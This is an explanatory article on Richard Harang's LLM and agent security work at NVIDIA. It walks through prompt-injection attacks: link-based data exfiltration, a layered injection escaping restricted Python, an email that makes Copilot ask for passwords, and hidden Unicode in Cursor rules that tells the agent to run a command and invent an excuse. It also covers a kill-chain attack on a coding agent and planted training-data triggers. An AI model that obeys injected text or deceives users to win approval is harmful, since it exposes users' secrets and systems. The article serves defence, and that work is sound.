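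In another attack, an injected document made the application display an innocent-looking link with session data hidden in its address. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker's server. Harang credited the security researcher Johann Rehberger with publicising the first version of the attack. The team's version got past a filter meant to remove links, but someone still had to click the link for it to work.

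The most serious case involved an application that answered questions about a dataset. It first checked that a question was on topic, then had an LLM write Python code to analyse the data, and ran the code in a restricted version of Python. The designers made the mistake of showing users the results of intermediate steps, including the topic check, which helped an attacker work out how to get past each one. They also left an indirect route from the restricted Python to the operating system.

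Harang credited the attack to his colleague Kai Greshake, who had led the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. The attack's outer layers got the request past the topic check and controlled how the application prepared it. The next layer made the LLM write malicious code, and the innermost escaped from the restricted Python and ran a command on the machine. The team first blocked the application's release. In the longer term, Harang wanted the code to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact.

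This was probably the case that NVIDIA later described in detail in *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, which lists the same layers in an account of an internal data-analysis application built with PandasAI, a third-party library. An outside researcher had publicly reported a problem with the library in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix in July. In November NVIDIA's team showed that it could still get around the protections, and the flaw became CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. The failed fix supports Harang's preference for isolating code over trying to filter out everything dangerous.

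Harang therefore mainly advised developers to treat an LLM's output as if it were controlled by an attacker, meaning anyone who could get text into the prompt. He recommended building tools as securely as if they were open to the whole internet, and keeping passwords and other secrets away from the LLM. In the TechTarget interview *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), he called most of this "old-fashioned application security".

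### Why he set jailbreaking aside

Harang's slide on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disobey its instructions or safety rules, was headed "Still not a security issue", with the qualification "Unless you really squint hard". He was using a narrow definition of security, based on properties such as keeping data confidential and preventing unauthorised changes. A user who persuades a chatbot to be rude has not necessarily gained access to anything. Harang told TechTarget that a user who jailbreaks a model gets the response they wanted, whereas an indirect injection lets an outsider influence what someone else sees.

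To limit the scope of the talk, he also left ethics, fairness and trustworthiness out of that definition, though he called them important. On his website, Harang says he has strong opinions on the ethics of machine learning and voices them frequently, but does very little research on the subject.

The best argument against Harang's view of jailbreaking is that the victim may be someone outside the conversation. If a model helps a user write malware, the user gets what they asked for and a stranger suffers. The model's refusal may have been the only thing preventing that harm, so defeating it looks a lot like bypassing any other security control. Some of Harang's colleagues worked on this basis. garak, a tool that Galinkin and Leon Derczynski presented the same week, tests whether models can be jailbroken and whether they will produce malware (NVIDIA, 2024). Pearce and Lucas had also included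 "harm and abuse" in the red team's assessments, and NVIDIA has people test for unacceptable outputs when deciding whether to release a model.

Greshake's attack further complicates the distinction because its outer layer was a guardrail bypass. Harang could reply that the main mistake was running untrusted code without a sandbox, and for that application he would be right. His position suits a company adding an LLM to its own software, because the company can control what the LLM can access. It is much less convincing for a developer releasing a powerful model to the public, because the developer can't control what users do with the answers.

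### What reasoning models changed

Harang told his audience that LLMs "don't reason, they make statistical predictions". He also taught that a model can't go back and correct a token once the software has picked it. In one slide's example, the non-word "hising" appeared in a sentence by chance, and the model could only continue from the mistake. This explanation of LLMs was common in 2024 but soon became outdated.

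OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the following month. Such models write out long workings before they answer, and their training rewards correct results. "LLMs don't reason" is no longer a good description of them. They still produce one token at a time and can't erase earlier ones, but they can detect a mistake in their working and try another approach, so an early error doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong.

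Harang had given two reasons for keeping an LLM inside its own security boundary: random errors can persist, and anyone who supplies input can influence the output. Reasoning models weaken the first reason, but the second applies however well a model reasons, because instructions and documents still arrive in the same stream. A better model may recognise more attacks, but it still has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text, and an attacker can write text designed to make it choose wrongly.

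An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a company can block someone who keeps trying, but a defense's low failure rate is not enough on its own when one successful attack could expose a database.

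Harang's conclusion would need revising if models could reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, even when attackers adapt. After reasoning models arrived, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, judged that the problem was still unsolved and that filters were not reliable enough. Like Harang, he recommended designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

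## AI agents and his present role at NVIDIA, 2025–2026

On 6 August 2025, Harang returned to Black Hat with Becca Lynch, who attacks AI systems for NVIDIA's red team. His talk a year earlier had mostly dealt with applications that answer questions. Companies were now also selling agents that browsed the web, wrote software and ran it on a developer's computer. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) showed how outsiders could take control of several such products.

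They called an application an agent if it met either of two conditions. It might feed the model's output back in as input to another request, or it might use permissions handed over by the user to act as that user. An assistant that can send email from someone's account is therefore an agent even if it calls the model only once. They then sorted applications by autonomy:

| Level | How the application works | What the developer can know |
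|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request to the model, one answer | The whole path |
| 1 | A fixed chain of calls | The whole path |
| 2 | Branches but no loops | Every possible path, but not which one a given request will take |
| 3 | Loops | Too little to check every path |

A simple RAG application is at level 1, because it always searches and then answers. A coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests and tries again until they pass is at level 3. If an agent can choose among k tools at each step, there are kⁿ possible sequences of n steps. With 5 tools and 10 steps, that is almost 9.8 million.

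Lynch and Harang reduced their attacks to one pattern, which they called the "Universal Antipattern":

1. Untrusted input enters the system.
2. Something that an attacker can manipulate, such as an LLM, processes it.
3. The result goes to a tool, which acts on it.

In one demonstration, an email with hidden instructions made Microsoft Copilot respond to a question about payroll by asking for the user's password. The password then went to the attacker in an image's web address. Witts (2025) reports in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* that Microsoft responded by removing external links from the output, but that researchers at Aim Labs later found ways around this.

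Another attack targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor reads project rules from a text file, and the rule on the slide appeared to be "Please only write secure code". A further instruction was hidden between two of those words, in Unicode characters that don't show on screen but still reach the LLM. One version told the agent to run the attacker's command and invent an excuse for it, so that the developer would approve. If Cursor's auto-run setting was on, the agent didn't need approval.

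### Why loops make it worse

One of the talk's three principles was "Once tainted, always untrusted." Harang had advised distrusting an LLM's output in 2024, and this principle extended that distrust to anything derived from the output. In a fixed chain of steps, taint only moves forward. If the third step reads a web page, the first two are still clean, and the developer knows exactly which later steps need protection. In a loop, the last step's output becomes the first step's input, so one malicious page can affect everything the agent does from then on.

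Loops also help an attacker who makes mistakes. One slide shows an agent trying to install a package from Harang's GitHub account under the misspelled name "bad_pands". When the installation failed, the agent corrected the name to "bad_panda" and tried again, whereas a simpler program would have stopped at the error.

Lynch and Harang advised giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs, identifying which of its actions could do harm, and requiring a person's approval for those actions once the agent has taken in untrusted data. They accepted that a planted document might still cause wrong answers, and suggested citations and user education to address that. This advice is sensible for a company designing its own application, but harder to apply to a general coding agent, which is useful largely because it can read other people's code and keep trying.

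### The AI Kill Chain

Security teams have long used the "Cyber Kill Chain", which divides an attack into stages so defenders can look for places to interrupt it. The talk included a three-stage version for AI, based on the pattern above. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, expanded it to five stages and a loop.

NVIDIA lists this post under Harang's name, along with the posts on sandboxing, CVEs and model signing discussed below. Such posts can have several authors, and NVIDIA also credits Daniel Teixeira, another member of the red team, with one of the posts on Harang's list (*Daniel Teixeira*). The posts are good evidence of positions Harang has put his name to, but not of work he did alone.

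The attacker begins with *recon*, learning how outside data reaches the model, what tools and libraries the application uses, and where its filters are. In the *poison* stage, the attacker places malicious input where the model will process it, ideally in a source that many users share. In the *hijack* stage, the model processes that input and starts to produce output that serves the attacker, such as a tool call with values the attacker chose.

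To *persist*, the attacker stores the instructions somewhere lasting, such as a shared database or the agent's memory of earlier sessions. *Impact* is the harm, which usually comes from a tool rather than the model itself. Attacks on agents also include *iterate/pivot*, in which the attacker uses each cycle to poison more sources, change the agent's goals or send it new orders.

The post illustrates the stages with a RAG application, where the loop plays no part. A coding agent shows all of them. Suppose an attacker targets a public software project, much as Lynch and Harang did in a demonstration with a fake bug report:

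| Stage | What the attacker does | Where a defender can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Finds a project whose developers use a coding agent, then experiments on a copy of the agent | Difficult, since both are public |
| Poison | Files a bug report telling readers to download and run a "diagnostic" script | Let the agent read reports only from known contributors |
| Hijack | Waits for a developer to ask the agent to fix open bugs, which leads it to the script | Check each command against the developer's request |
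| Persist | Uses the script to add instructions to the agent's configuration file | Block changes to that file |
| Iterate/pivot | Makes the agent fetch new orders, or share the altered file with colleagues | Block unknown addresses and review changes before sharing them |
| Impact | Sends the developer's passwords and keys to a server | Block the connection and keep keys away from the agent |

The defences in the middle of the table are less dependable than the later ones because they rely on judging whether a bug report is malicious or a command fits the request, and a skilled attacker will make both look reasonable. Blocking a connection doesn't require interpreting the text, and it could interrupt this attack at the download, the new orders and the theft. But an attacker might host the script on a site that the developer has to allow, such as GitHub.

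The red team tested a related attack in 2026. In April, NVIDIA described how a compromised dependency (outside code that a project relies on) could redirect a coding agent through a configuration file that the agent trusted. OpenAI replied that this did not add much risk, since a compromised dependency is already dangerous. That is fair about the initial break-in, because the attacker's code is already running, but the agent gives that code another way to act, through changes that a developer may mistake for the agent's ordinary work.

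### Keeping a coding agent in a sandbox

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* turned this thinking into specific rules for coding agents. It came out on 30 January 2026, the date that Crawford (2026) gives in *NVIDIA Red Team Releases AI Agent Security Framework Amid Rising Sandbox Threats*. The red team considers three controls mandatory:

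- **Network access.** The agent may connect only to approved addresses. Otherwise an attacker could control the computer remotely or copy its passwords and source code. The guidance also restricts DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the lookups.
- **Writes outside the workspace.** The agent may not change files outside the project folder. Some of those files run automatically. If the agent alters `~/.zshrc`, for instance, the attacker's code runs the next time the developer opens a terminal, outside the sandbox.
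- **Writes to configuration files.** The agent may not change its own settings or extensions, even inside the project folder. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned one can spread to everybody who copies the project. Only a person editing the file by hand may change it.

The operating system has to enforce these limits because the agent's own software can inspect a command only before it starts, and the command can then launch other programs. Suppose a developer lets the agent run a project's tests without asking for approval. If the agent has just written a test that contacts an attacker's server, running the approved command will make the connection. Operating system controls apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

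The guidance also rejects "allow once, run many", in which the software saves an approval and reuses it. A developer might have a good reason to let the agent edit `~/.zshrc` today. If the software saves that approval, an injected instruction can make the agent edit the same file tomorrow without anyone noticing.

All this has a cost in convenience. Developers use agents to avoid doing every step themselves, and someone who has to approve dozens of harmless actions will probably stop reading the requests. NVIDIA's answer is to reserve approval for unusual cases:

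1. The company blocks access to the most sensitive files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent can read and write freely in the project folder, except for configuration files.
3. The company permits particular outside actions that the work requires, such as reading one key.
4. The agent must ask about anything else, every time.

This should work well if the second and third rules cover most requests on an ordinary day. If they don't, refusing to remember approvals will make the fatigue worse. The guidance includes no measurements of how many requests would still need approval, so a company would have to find out by trying it.

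The three controls leave several risks. A project may already contain malicious start-up commands when the developer downloads it. Many sandboxes share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw there could let code escape. Passwords may be available inside the sandbox, where old files and keys can also build up. The red team therefore recommends putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, running it in a virtual machine with its own kernel, supplying only short-lived credentials for the current task, and rebuilding the environment regularly.

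The guidance deliberately leaves out incorrect or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. This is a large exception because an injected instruction could make the agent put a security hole in the program it is writing without leaving the project folder or breaking any of the three rules. The developer would still have to find the hole before release.

NVIDIA has since built similar controls into OpenShell, its software for running agents. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to limit blast radius from prompt injection* (2026) describes file limits enforced by the Linux kernel and a network filter that blocks connections by default. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform and published new guidance on OpenShell. Revell's *Nvidia launches security platform to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the company claimed its tools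 could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody can check this claim directly, and NVIDIA has an interest in making it. Harang has publicly supported the platform, but there is no evidence that he helped build it.

### Making models less likely to obey

Sandboxing limits the damage after a model has followed an injected instruction. In 2026, Tamas Voros, who had worked with Harang at Sophos, introduced NXDirection, a defence from NVIDIA's red team that instead works on the model itself. The name probably refers to the NX ("no-execute") bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as code.

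*CounterSteer* (2026), a separate defence of the same general kind, shows how this can work. A model represents each token internally as a point in space, much as the film-review network did with words. The researchers collect cases in which the model followed an injected instruction and cases in which it resisted, and compare the averages:

d = mean(h | followed) − mean(h | resisted)

h is the model's internal representation and d is a direction in that space. If moving h along d makes the model more likely to treat text as an instruction, moving it the other way should make that less likely. The researchers test both on attacks they have set aside. They then subtract a fixed amount of d from the representation of every token that comes from a tool, while keeping the size of the representation the same. The model should still be able to use the information in a web page without obeying instructions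 in it.

The defence also changes harmless content, which can make the model slightly worse at ordinary work. The right direction differs between models, and applying the change requires access to the model's internal values, which a company using someone else's model over the internet usually doesn't have.

This kind of defence, if it works, would make injections rarer, but it would still be unsafe to assume that none will succeed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares prompt injection with buffer overflows, an old type of attack in which data overwrites a program's memory and may run as code. The NX bit helped against buffer overflows, but defenders also needed safer programming languages and several other protections. This is only an analogy, but it supports using a defence like Voros's inside a sandbox rather than in place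 of one.

### Should an AI model have a CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* is a more contentious post, dated 26 September 2025 in NVIDIA's *Security for AI*. It starts from the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. Harang had set jailbreaking aside a year earlier because of the same narrow idea of security.

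The post proposes two tests. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks one of those guarantees, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that a CVE would help people find and fix it. According to the post, most attacks fail both tests. Someone with unlimited access to almost any model can try to copy it, extract training data or find inputs that fool it, so a CVE for each model would only repeat that fact.

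It compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed on the query. Similarly, if a malicious model file runs code when someone loads it, the fault is in the file format or the loading software. Harang's LangChain findings fit this well, since the CVEs were issued for LangChain, whose developers could fix it, and not for the LLMs that wrote the dangerous commands.

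One possible exception, according to the post, is a hidden trigger. An attacker can plant one by tampering with training data, and the model then behaves normally until a certain input appears. The compromise is specific to a particular set of model files, and users could check whether they have those files.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours the opposite policy of adding new standards for AI vulnerabilities to the CVE program, so that defenders can share information through a system they already trust. One can take the argument further than Palo Alto Networks does. Developers release models in numbered versions and retrain them to correct faults. If one version reliably leaks a piece of private training data and the next does not, users of the first would benefit from a warning, even though all models can leak something. Such a case should arguably pass the post's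 second test but would probably fail its first, since the model is still doing what it was trained to do.

The argument is therefore convincing for general types of attack but weaker for reproducible faults in one version of a model. It would still be hard to tell when a developer had fixed such a fault, because a slightly different prompt might bring it back. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has a stake in who is held responsible. A separate catalogue for model faults might satisfy both sides.

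### Signing models

The post treats tampered model files as a supply-chain problem, and one remedy is model signing. The publisher runs each of the model's files, including its weights and settings, through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if the file does. The publisher then signs a list of these codes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the codes, and the check fails if anyone has altered a file.

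The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) set out the standard format that June. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. A publisher could unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it.

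Harang describes himself on his résumé as the "NVIDIA lead on initiating" the OpenSSF project. Maruseac and colleagues thank him by name as a contributor, but *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) names Martin Sablotny and Daniel Major as co-leads from NVIDIA. Harang probably led NVIDIA's part in starting the project, while Sablotny and Major helped lead its development.

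### His role by December 2026

Harang is still at NVIDIA, where his title has risen from Principal to Distinguished Security Architect. NVIDIA's biography of him listed the old title in February 2026, and his Bluesky profile listed the new one by November, so the change probably came between those dates, unless the biography was out of date.

His duties extend beyond the red team's research. By his own account, he designed security processes for more than 600 models on NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's software platform for businesses, and trained security staff until four business units could handle AI security on their own. He also says he cut security approval times from weeks to days and worked with Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic to fix problems in products that NVIDIA uses. These claims concern internal work, and no outside source confirms the figures.

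Witts's report of the 2025 talk could mean that Lynch and Harang led the red team, or only that they led the presentation. Their slides list ten team members, including both of them, but don't name a leader.
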